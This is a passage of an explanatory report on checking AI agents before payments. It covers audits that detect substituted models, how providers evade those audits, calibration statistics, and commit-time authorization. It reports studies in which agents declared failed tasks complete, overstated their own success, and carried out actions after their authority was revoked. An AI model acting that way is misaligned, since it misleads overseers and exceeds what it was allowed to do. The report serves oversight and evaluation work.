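If both are the same model, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the ranks cluster, something has changed. The provider can't easily recognise the audit because each prompt goes to the endpoint only once and can come from ordinary conversations.

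The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 5% and varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from none to all. On average across those shares, the test detected 39% to 64% of substitutions when three models were compressed to 4 bits per weight. For versions compressed to 8 bits, the average was only 5% to 13%, so a provider could serve one with little risk of detection. The test also requires a local copy of the weights, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

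Comparing text can also pick up irrelevant differences. When Zhu and colleagues applied the older test from *Model Equality Testing* to a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the test detected a difference every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

### One-word answers and tool choices

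Bruckner's method works from short answers and doesn't need the model's weights. Models complete ten tasks in four languages, such as picking a random number, naming a favourite colour or flipping a coin. Bruckner collected 326,047 answers from 165 models for $34.44. The method measures the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Two halves of the same model's answers had a median distance of 0.14, compared with 0.46 for different models.

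With all 40 combinations of task and language, the test's equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts the same share of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word questions, the rate was 10.6%.

An error rate of 7.3% is impressive for the price, but it's high for a gate. Suppose a company checks 1,000 endpoints, of which 10 serve the wrong model. The test would catch about nine of the 10 and also accuse about 72 of the 990 honest ones:

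990 × 0.073 ≈ 72

Only about one alarm in nine would be real. Errors are also more common when the reference answers come from a different provider. The method doesn't yet cover models that always reason before answering. Bruckner left them out because their one-word answers come from a different process.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test a model's choice of tools, the behaviour that matters most for an agent. They offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to send an e-mail, and record which one it picks. They shuffle the order and keep the descriptions similar so that any preference comes from the model. An audit uses 20 situations with 50 tries each and costs well under a dollar.

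The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models, and it never reported a difference when a model was compared with itself. The researchers then added hidden instructions, as providers often do, to five unchanged models, using three versions of the instructions for each. Their test wrongly reported a different model in one of the 15 cases, compared with 10 for the test from *Model Equality Testing* and eight for the rank-based test.

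Wang and colleagues also audited nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Their test accepted seven of the endpoints, the rank-based test accepted two, and the test from *Model Equality Testing* accepted one. Nobody outside the providers knows which test was right, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that a rejection proves substitution.

### Changed settings can look like a changed model

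*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports much worse results for all these tests. A provider of coding agents may legitimately switch a model's reasoning on or off, change how randomly it picks words, or add project notes to its instructions. When Lu and colleagues made such changes to genuine models, each of six existing tests wrongly rejected honest providers in at least some configurations. Three of the six, including the rank-based test, rejected every honest service that had turned reasoning off.

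AgentProv's test exceeded its intended 5% false alarm rate in all 18 settings. This is consistent with the earlier result of one false alarm in 15, because Wang and colleagues had changed only the hidden instructions, and only on small models.

Asking more questions makes false alarms more common, because a larger sample makes smaller differences detectable, including harmless ones. When Lu and colleagues compared services with a single reference configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false-alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%.

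Their own method starts with a list of the configurations that the provider may use, usually six to nine. The auditor runs coding tasks on the genuine model in each of them and calculates how well each configuration *g* explains the suspect's behaviour, as a probability *p_g*. It rejects the provider's claim only if every configuration fails:

max *p_g* ≤ 0.05

All the evidence has to fit a single configuration of the genuine model. A substitute fails if its tool choices match the genuine model only with reasoning on and its word choices match only with reasoning off.

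The method kept false alarms within the limit in all 18 settings. Given one honest service and one substitute picked at random, it would score the substitute as more suspicious 99% of the time on average. It also worked on recent closed models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It was weakest at detecting a model blended with a small share of its predecessor. Lu and colleagues chose the settings to test their own method, and all the tasks involved coding, so a company with a payment agent would have to build its own version.

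*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a cheaper test that uses 250 requests. The test could reject an unchanged model if settings had changed.

### Providers that hide a substitution

The tests above are harder to pass by accident than on purpose. Cai and colleagues studied providers that try to avoid detection and found weaknesses in every method that relies only on text:

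- Software trained to tell a compressed model's text from the original's was right about half the time, no better than guessing.
- Asking a model who made it worked poorly once the provider had told the model to claim a different identity.
- Scores on standard exams barely moved. One model with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.8%.
- When a provider replaced 20% of the answers, the test from *Model Equality Testing* did about as well as chance.

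A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The probabilities that a model assigns to its words are stronger evidence than its text, but many providers don't disclose them. Even with these probabilities, according to the abstract of a later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, normal variation between runs hides the difference between the genuine model and a substitute. The abstract calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends trusted hardware.

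Newer tests detect some of the substitutions that defeated older ones. When a provider replaced only 10% of its answers with a substitute model's, *API-TAIL* (2026) detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) can also estimate the share of replaced answers if it already has a fingerprint of the substitute.

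A determined provider can still deceive an audit. In one of AgentProv's tests, a provider used GPT-4o for half the requests and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for the rest, and passed the audit. In another, the researchers trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices. The small model passed on situations from its training but failed on new ones, so auditors should keep some of their questions private.

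### What unofficial resellers served

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular services, using a tool that identifies a model from its answers to prepared questions.

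Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed to match the advertised model, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official ones. Two resellers charged for GPT-5 but returned answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the tool was right 96% of the time, so tool errors are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

In four of the 11 mismatches, the answers matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. The resellers may have used whatever model they had available, or the tool may have confused closely related models. A gate should refuse any substitute, even a newer or larger one, because a company's evidence about GPT-5-mini doesn't apply to GPT-5.

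These figures are for three resellers at the end of 2025, whose answers were compared with those of the official providers. A company whose agent makes payments is better off buying directly from the developer or an authorised cloud service, which removes the middleman most likely to cheat and requires no extra technical work.

### Evidence for one payment

In the running example, B has replaced A by the time the payment falls due on Wednesday. The provider may be open about the change, or it may keep claiming to serve A. Suppose the gate accepts only A and has just one kind of evidence:

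| Evidence | Provider says it serves B | Provider claims to serve A |
|---|---|---|
| Seal that names the snapshot | Blocked | Paid |
| Hardware attestation tied to the response | Blocked | Blocked |
| Proof of inference for the response | Blocked | Blocked |
| Outside test on Monday | Paid | Paid |
| Outside test on Wednesday morning | Probably blocked | Probably blocked, unless the provider recognises the test |

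Monday's test fails to stop the payment because B was not yet running. Repeating the test just before the payment shortens the gap but doesn't close it, since the test questions and the payment are still separate requests. If a provider replaces one answer in ten, the substitution is what *API-TAIL* calls "invisible in any single response". An audit may miss it, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that the payment came from the substitute. Even if the audit detects it, the company learns not to trust the endpoint, but not whether the substitute produced this payment.

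A seal, an attestation or a proof can cover the exact response that contains the payment. The gate can check that the signature includes the account number and the amount, that the response answers this request, and that the model is A. Only the seal depends on the provider being honest about the model, but it is the easiest for a provider to introduce. A company could require a seal on every payment and run outside tests between payments to check whether the seals are accurate.

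Until providers offer any of these, the company can request A by its fixed identifier and compare that identifier with the model name in the response. This will detect a version change that the provider openly reports, but it can't detect a false name because the name is unsigned. For many companies, an openly reported change is the more likely problem.

### The right model can still behave differently

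A gate also needs to check more than identity. All three resellers in the audit by Zhang and colleagues appeared to serve genuine Gemini-2.5-flash, but they averaged 37% on questions from US medical licensing exams, compared with 83.8% for the official service. On legal questions, they scored at least 40 percentage points lower than the official service.

The researchers didn't establish the cause. Hidden instructions or different settings could have reduced the accuracy, or the fingerprint could have missed a substituted model. A second test found no difference from the official model on competition mathematics, but found one at all three resellers on two sets of harmful requests. A hospital that tested the official service and then bought from one of these resellers would have had a matching fingerprint but less than half the accuracy.

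An agent with approved weights but different settings can behave less like the one the company tested than a copy with altered weights would. Lu and colleagues measured how far an agent's behaviour moved from that of the genuine model in its default configuration. Three altered versions of the weights, including one compressed to 4 bits, moved it by 1.7 to 3.1 units, while three legitimate configuration changes, with the weights intact, moved it by 4.6 to 13.5.

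Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid accusing honest providers, so their method accepts any configuration the provider is allowed to use. A gate has to make sure that the company's own evidence, including its calibration record, still applies, and that evidence comes from one configuration. The company could use the same method but accept only the configuration it approved. The test would then reject a provider that switched reasoning off, even if it served the right model throughout.

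## How much evidence shows that a model is calibrated for a risk class?

A company that knows which model is running, and in which configuration, can look up that model's record. The record has to show how often the model is right at each level of confidence, on decisions like the one it is about to make. Twenty decisions can expose a badly overconfident model, but it takes hundreds to show that a model's confidence is accurate to within two percentage points, and thousands to show that it errs less than once in 1,000 decisions. Few companies are likely to make that many high-stakes decisions before the provider replaces the model.

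### Measuring calibration

Let *c* be the confidence a model reports for a decision, and let *Y* be 1 if the decision turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the definition of calibration as a formula. For every confidence level *p* that the model reports,

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*

The vertical bar means "given that". Calibration for a risk class *r* requires the same thing within that class:

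Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*, class = *r*) = *p*

Before measuring calibration, the company has to define "right". For a payment, it could mean that the company owed the money and the correct amount reached the correct account. An agent's confidence that it has finished its task is different from its confidence that the payment was right, and may be high even when the money went to the wrong supplier.

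The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the decisions into bands by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of decisions in each band:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |average confidence in band *b* − accuracy in band *b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of decisions in band *b*, and *N* is the total.

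In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to solve them. It solved nine of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open.

| Stated confidence | Problems | Average confidence | Solved | Gap in points |
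|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 |

The weighted average of the gaps is 51.3 points, or an ECE of 0.513. The last row covers a single problem, so it contributes little to the average and provides almost no evidence of how the model does at 90% confidence. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses ten bands instead of five. Narrower bands can expose problems that wider ones average away, but each one has fewer cases.

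The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*c_i* − *Y_i*)²

A perfect score is 0. A right decision at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident mistakes make the score much worse. A model that always reported 50% would score 0.25. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra scored 0.351, so it would have scored better by reporting 50% for every problem.

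### A perfect total can hide a bad class

Suppose a model makes 900 routine decisions and 100 high-stakes ones, all with 95% confidence. It gets 97% of the routine decisions right and 77% of the high-stakes ones:

900 × 0.97 + 100 × 0.77 = 873 + 77 = 950

| Class | Decisions | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 95% | 97% | 0.02 | 0.030 |
| High-stakes | 100 | 95% | 77% | 0.18 | 0.210 |
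| Both together | 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.048 |

The model looks perfectly calibrated across all the decisions because its errors cancel out. It is slightly underconfident on the routine decisions and seriously overconfident on the rest, but there are nine times as many routine ones. The Brier score doesn't reveal the problem either, since a calibrated model that always reported 95% would also score 0.048.

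The total also doesn't show where the errors are. High-stakes decisions are a tenth of all decisions but account for 23 of the 50 mistakes. If the gate sends only payments below 90% confidence to a manager, it sends none of the high-stakes payments, and all 23 wrong ones go out. A company that had measured the class separately could set the gate to treat 95% confidence as 77% for high-stakes payments, and a manager would then see all of them.

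Differences like this occur in real models, though they are usually smaller. *GLiDE* (2026) reports an overall ECE of 2.0% for a model built to make quick decisions, but the ECE ranges from 1.8% on language tasks to 7.5% on knowledge questions. Some of that spread could be chance, because small samples tend to inflate the ECE. These are subject areas rather than risk classes, but the overall figure would still mislead a company that used the model mainly for knowledge questions.

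Calibration may also be worse for high-stakes decisions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence grew as questions got harder, because the models lowered their confidence too little. High-stakes decisions can be harder because large contracts often have more conditions and a model has seen fewer of them, although a payment of 2 million euros can be as simple as one of 200 euros.

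### Calibrated decisions can still be wrong or costly

The model in the earlier example that always reported 70% was perfectly calibrated, but its confidence didn't help identify which decisions to review. Correcting a coding agent's confidence had a similar result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents try to fix 100 software problems, then asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely each fix was to work. With GPT-5.2-Codex, only 35% of the fixes worked, and the ECE of the estimates was 0.42. The researchers reduced the ECE to 0.01 by rescaling the estimates with a curve that converts stated confidence into an observed success rate. But the rescaled estimates were no better at distinguishing working fixes from failed ones. A working fix received a higher estimate than a failed one only 58% of the time, when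 chance would give 50%.

Confidence can also be poorly calibrated but still useful for ranking. In the mathematics test, the confidence scores were far too high, but a solved problem had received a higher score than an unsolved one 71% of the time. A company could use scores like these to decide which payments to review first, but not to decide which ones are safe to skip.

Neither calibration nor accuracy limits the size of a loss. Suppose two models each make 1,000 payments and get 99% of them right. One model's ten mistakes are all refunds of 50 euros, so they cost at most 500 euros. The other makes nine such mistakes and sends 2 million euros to a criminal. If both models reported 99% confidence for every payment, they have the same ECE and Brier score.

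Even a calibrated confidence of 99.9% on the 2-million-euro payment leaves an expected loss of 2,000 euros:

0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000

The company will lose either nothing or possibly the whole 2 million euros, though, rather than 2,000. To limit the loss, it needs a cap on payments or a way to recall them.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose a model has made *n* independent decisions in a risk class without an error. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

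(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The next table applies it to a company that makes ten high-stakes payments a week.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at ten a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Nearly 6 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 575 years |

A single error raises the number of cases the company needs to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 to about 4,700. The count restarts at zero with each new snapshot, so a company that relied only on its own payments could never demonstrate the rates in the last two rows.

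People easily overestimate what a short clean record shows. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, checked a program that graded AI answers by reviewing 25 answers it had marked correct. All 25 were correct, but Sánchez notes that up to roughly 13% of such answers could still be wrong. The rule of three gives a similar figure:

3 / 25 = 12%

Calibration is easier to establish than a very low error rate. To measure accuracy near 95% to within two percentage points, a company needs about 460 decisions, and to measure it to within one point, it needs about 1,800. When the model's stated confidence is around 70%, outcomes vary more, so measuring accuracy to within two points takes about 2,000 decisions. The company needs a separate sample for each confidence band in each risk class, so three classes with five bands each could require 15 samples.

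In the earlier example, Snapshot A was right 190 times out of 200 when it stated 95% confidence. Its observed accuracy matches its confidence exactly, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. That record may be good enough for small refunds, but it isn't enough to show that the snapshot meets a rule limiting the gap between confidence and accuracy to two points for large transfers.

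A bad model is much easier to detect. If a model's 95% confidence were accurate, it would average one mistake in 20 decisions and make five or more in only about one of every 400 sets of 20. The overconfident model in the example above gets 77% of its high-stakes decisions right, so it would average between four and five mistakes. A company should therefore start checking after the first few decisions, even though it can't yet approve a model. It should also be wary of short runs of correct decisions, because the overconfident model would get ten in a row right about 7% of the time.

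All of these numbers are valid only if the decisions are independent. In the mathematics test, one argument solved two linked problems and another solved three, so the nine successes were fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence. Payments can be linked in the same way. Suppose a company makes 3,000 payments to 300 suppliers, each of which sent ten near-identical invoices. If the model tends to get all ten of a supplier's invoices right or all ten wrong, the record provides about as much evidence as a number of independent cases closer to 300 than 3,000.

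### Simulation, near misses and expert review

A company that can't wait six years could instead have the model decide on 3,000 constructed payments in an afternoon, including types of fraud the model has never encountered. But the resulting error rate depends on which cases the company constructs.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested AI agents on websites altered to create obstacles. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and declared the job finished without checking the order. Four of the six agents that worked from text declared almost every altered task complete, but 54% to 85% of those tasks had failed. This simulation exposes a weakness that a payment agent might share, but it doesn't measure how often a real bank's system would falsely report success, so the company can't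 use the failure rate as a forecast.

Simulations can also be too easy. Sánchez gave agents from six AI labs financial questions, first with only the relevant documents and then with those documents mixed into a larger collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 67.5%. A company that tested its payment agent on neatly sorted invoices would probably overestimate the agent's accuracy.

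Near misses are wrong decisions that someone caught in time, and they are more common than losses. Suppose a model makes 12 wrong payment decisions in a year and managers stop them all, so the company loses no money. A count of losses would omit these errors, but all 12 belong in the model's calibration record.

The number of errors that nobody caught is harder to estimate from near misses. If managers catch nine wrong payments out of ten, one or two more probably got through in addition to the 12 they stopped. If they catch only half, about 12 more did. Planting errors, as Weber and Taneja recommend, would help the company estimate the share that managers catch.

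Expert review can provide outcomes for cases with no obvious answer, such as whether a model chose a suitable supplier. It is slow and expensive, and experts can repeat the model's mistake if they rely on the same false information. But grading errors can badly distort a calibration measurement. Sánchez's grading program rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". At first, 72% of the answers graded wrong had a confidence of 80 or more out of 100. The share fell to about half under provisional scoring that drew on human review.

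These substitutes work best for finding faults and for deciding whether a model is ready for a supervised trial. A company can reject a model that fails many of 3,000 simulated payments, but a perfect score doesn't show that the model's error rate on real payments is below 1 in 1,000.

### What tests of AI agents found in 2026

In most tests in 2026, AI agents overestimated their own success, often by a large margin. The table combines Kaddour and colleagues' results on software repairs with Sánchez's results on financial documents. The Sánchez rows include only answers with a confidence of 90 or more.

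| Test | Model | Average confidence | Success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 |
| Software repairs | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 |
| Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 |
| Relevant financial documents only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% | 15.6 |
| Financial documents buried among others | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.4% | 81.4% | 17.0 |
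| Relevant financial documents only | Claude Fable 5 | 94.5% | 94.8% | −0.3 |
| Financial documents buried among others | Claude Fable 5 | 93.5% | 88.9% | 4.6 |

The software results are for older models. The financial test is closer to a payment agent's work, and there the gap between confidence and accuracy depended heavily on the model. Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated on its most confident answers when it had only the relevant documents, but it was right on only 65% of the answers to which it gave a confidence of 80 to 89, so a good result in one band doesn't carry over to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol put all 123 of its answers in the top band, so a gate could not use the bands to separate them. Sánchez used only 41 questions, with three attempts at each. The grading program also rejected some correct answers, so the real gaps are probably smaller.

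Two models can report the same confidence and succeed at very different rates. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing a computer task before starting it. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the easier of two task sets, GLM-5.2's confidence exceeded its success rate by 13 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B's by 38. On the harder set, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

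Agents can still overestimate their progress after they finish working. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which perceive and act in a physical or simulated environment. The models' forecasts became more accurate as they worked, but at the end they still overestimated how much they had completed.

Several models may not catch each other's mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict the outcome of each repair in advance, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped more, reducing the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

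In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their results less when they had more information about the task, while more reasoning made virtually no difference. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained small models by rewarding confidence that matched the outcome. The models got better at predicting which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. A payment agent trained this way might learn that foreign invoices are difficult but not notice when it had misread one.

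Some models are well calibrated on narrow decisions. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) compared models that extract facts from police reports of car crashes, using 2,465 human-labelled cases. One leading language model had a calibration error of 0.0027, while another's was roughly ten times as large. These were single decisions about a text, not tasks with many steps. A company may therefore get more reliable confidence estimates by asking a model whether the account number matches the supplier's contract than by asking whether the whole payment is correct.

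None of these tests measured a payment or medication agent within a defined risk class, so they can't replace a company's own evidence.

### Guessing is not the same as poor calibration

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to mistake for a measure of calibration. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and instructs models to answer only if they are confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the rate as

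incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + questions left unanswered)

It measures the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't get fully right. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version, which has 3,000 private questions and allows no tools. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

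| Model | Date | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

These percentages are not the share of all answers that were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Of every 100 questions, it missed 42 and gave a wrong answer to about five of them:

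42 × 0.11 ≈ 5

It left the other 37 unanswered or got them partly right. It answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, which got 48% right, but it also guessed more often.

The test doesn't collect confidence levels, so it can't measure calibration. Suppose a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, reports 20% confidence each time, and is right on one guess in five. Those guesses are perfectly calibrated, but the model's guessing rate is 100%.

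The rate could still help a company choose a model. If an invoice lacks an account number, an agent that stops is safer than one that makes up a number. But an agent can normally look up a missing fact, and a test without tools doesn't show whether it would.

### A gate that checks a claim

*The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026) proposes a pass-or-fail check, based partly on confidence, before an agent acts on a claim. It is an individual Internet-Draft from June and has no standing as a standard. A payment agent could submit the claim that a supplier has moved its account to a new bank. A separate fact-checker would examine the claim and return a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1, and the result of trying to overturn the verdict with adversarial tests. Fixed rules then determine whether the agent may act.

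| Verdict on the claim | Confidence | Adversarial tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | At or above the threshold | Verdict held up | Act |
| Supported | At or above the threshold | Not run | Halt |
| Supported | Any | Verdict was vulnerable | Halt |
| Supported | Below the threshold | Verdict held up, or not run | Halt |
| Refuted | Any | Any | Halt |
| Unverifiable or unknown | Any | Any | Halt |
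| Error | – | – | Halt |

Only one combination lets the agent act. High confidence can't make up for a missing test, so the draft fits the argument for mandatory checks better than a weighted score does.

The fact-checker can't choose a convenient threshold for each claim because the threshold is fixed in a published rule document. Changing it requires a new document with its own identifier. Krausz also ties the confidence scale behind the threshold to a published dataset. The fact-checker's operator must name the dataset and its version, the random seed and the scoring method so others can repeat the measurement.

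The party that relies on the result then repeats the decision itself:

1. It verifies the signature on the receipt.
2. It fetches the rule document and confirms that its hash matches the one in the receipt.
3. It applies the rules to the verdict, the confidence and the test result.
4. It confirms that it reaches the same recommendation and the same decision to act or halt.
5. It confirms that the receipt has not expired.

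If any step fails, the agent has to halt. An operator therefore can't sign "act" when its own numbers require "halt". The operator could still report a confidence of 0.91 when 0.70 would be accurate, and the recomputation would pass. Krausz recommends that relying parties occasionally compare receipts with the published test. These comparisons might reveal a persistent bias but wouldn't stop the first bad payment.

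Meeting the dataset requirement is also weak evidence that a model is calibrated. Krausz's example is a program that scores 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. A single score like that doesn't show whether claims with a confidence of 0.91 are right 91% of the time, and public claims are a poor stand-in for supplier invoices. The receipt doesn't have to include the calibration details.

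More importantly, the draft calibrates the fact-checker, not the model that acts. In the running example, snapshot B could ask the fact-checker to confirm the supplier's new bank, receive a valid "act", and then enter the wrong amount. The gate would have no evidence of how often B is right. The fact-checker's answer is useful as one of the signed statements in an action-based design, but a company that relies on B's own confidence needs a separate calibration record for B.

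### Where the UK government asks for calibration

The reference model in *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office, links the required evidence to risk and places each AI service in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Typical use | Main technical check | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Searching non-personal content | Offline evaluation | 70% |
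| R2, medium | Drafting, non-binding guidance | Calibration and monitoring for drift | 85% |
| R3, high | Deciding which benefit claims to handle first | Formal validation and a gradual release | 92% |
| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences | Independent tests | 95%, with a confidence interval |

Calibration appears by name only at R2, although the formal validation at R3 and the independent tests at R4 could include it. Every service must report its accuracy, the largest accuracy gap between protected groups, its rate of unsupported claims, and how reliably it refuses unsafe requests, but not its calibration. An R4 service that was right 95% of the time would meet the accuracy requirement even if it reported 99.9% confidence on every decision.

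The model also sets no minimum number of test cases for its accuracy floors. A service that got 19 out of 20 cases right would reach 95%, although the confidence interval would run from about 76% to 99%. The model requires the interval at R4, so whoever approves the service can at least see this uncertainty. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval to reach 95%, which would take more than 70 cases even with no errors.

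CDDO assigns a tier to a service, not to each decision the service makes. The model in the earlier example, which made 900 routine decisions and 100 high-stakes ones, would pass the R4 floor because its overall accuracy is exactly 95%. Its accuracy on the high-stakes decisions alone is 77%, which would fail even the R2 floor. CDDO already limits the accuracy gap between protected groups to three points at R4. A similar limit between risk classes would catch this model's 20-point gap.

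## When does a passed check stop being valid?

If a gate checks an agent on Monday and lets it act on Wednesday, the result may no longer be valid, even if it was correct on Monday. By Wednesday, the provider may have replaced the model, the calibration record may be a year old, or the agent may face a kind of payment that nobody tested.

### Approvals tied to named versions

Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract records the exact versions of the context, rules, component (such as the model), input and output that the reviewer approved. If any of these changes before the action, the approval lapses. Even if none changes, the gate reruns every applicable test under the current policy before the action.

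The approval stays valid if the reviewer becomes unavailable afterward, because the contract checks availability only when it requests the review. For example, if a manager approves a payment at 10:00 and goes home at 10:05, the payment is still approved.

Zabolotnii tested these rules on 18 traces, which are short scripted sequences of events. Each trace ends with a proposed action and specifies what the gate should do. Zabolotnii compared the full contract with three simpler versions.

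| Version of the gate | Correct decisions, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Full contract | 18 |
| Assumes that a reviewer is always available | 16 |
| Accepts old verification and approvals after the context or policy changes | 13 |
| Requires every current test to pass but keeps no history | 12 |

Accepting old approvals led to five wrong decisions. The gate that kept no history did even worse, although it required every test to pass. A gate has to record which version each result belongs to, or it can combine a current test with an outdated approval.

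Zabolotnii wrote both the traces and the correct answers, so the perfect score shows only that the program follows its own rules. The traces also don't show how often a harmless change would void an approval. If someone corrects a typo in a payment reference, the input gets a new version and the manager has to approve again. Too many repeat approvals could lead to the careless clicking that NIST warned about.

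### Checking again when the payment becomes final

A gate can compare all the right versions and still do so too early. Suppose it clears a transfer, and the manager withdraws the approval two seconds later, just before the payment system sends the money. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization to close this gap. The system that makes the effect permanent checks the authority in the same indivisible step, so nothing can change between the check and the action. It requires a complete justification, which consists of:

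- a live approval for this exact action
- current versions of the facts the approval relied on
- completion of any steps that had to come first
- a match between the request and the approved action
- permission for the agent to act by this route, which ends if someone cancels its task

All of these must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro illustrates why with a support ticket, and the same problem could occur with a payment. Suppose a manager approves a payment when the supplier's record is at version 7. The supplier then changes its bank details, which creates version 8. A second manager approves a payment to the new account but later withdraws that approval. A gate that checked each item separately would accept the first manager's approval, which is still live, and the version 8 record, which is current. It would then pay an account that no live approval covers. Commit-time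 authorization refuses the payment because the first manager's justification has an outdated record and the second manager's has a withdrawn approval.

Failures like these have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for three deployed agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 cases, the approval never covered the action the agent carried out. In the other five, the product still accepted an approval after the facts behind it had changed, for example because a script was rewritten or a policy became stricter.

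Agents often fail to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks in which their authority changed partway through, with the authorization rule stated in the prompt. Without notice of the change, all five mostly went ahead with unauthorized actions, even when they could have looked it up. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these actions for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma.

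Enforcement worked better. In a test with coding agents, a system that checked only the target's version carried out all 12 attempts to publish software after someone had revoked the approval. The system with commit-time authorization carried out none. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

Commit-time authorization covers only the facts that the policy lists. In the running example, it would miss the switch from snapshot A to snapshot B unless the company had listed the snapshot in use as one of those facts. The company also has to put the check in the last system it controls before the money leaves.

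### Expiry dates

Some evidence goes out of date without any change that a gate could detect. Criminals invent new kinds of fraud while a model's weights stay the same, and a provider may alter something that no fingerprint covers. With an expiry date, a company has to repeat the check even if it hasn't noticed a change.

The draft by Krausz, in which a fact-checker signs a receipt for a claim, allows for three separate dates:

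| What expires | Effect on a new action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The gate must halt | A new receipt, signed with a current key |
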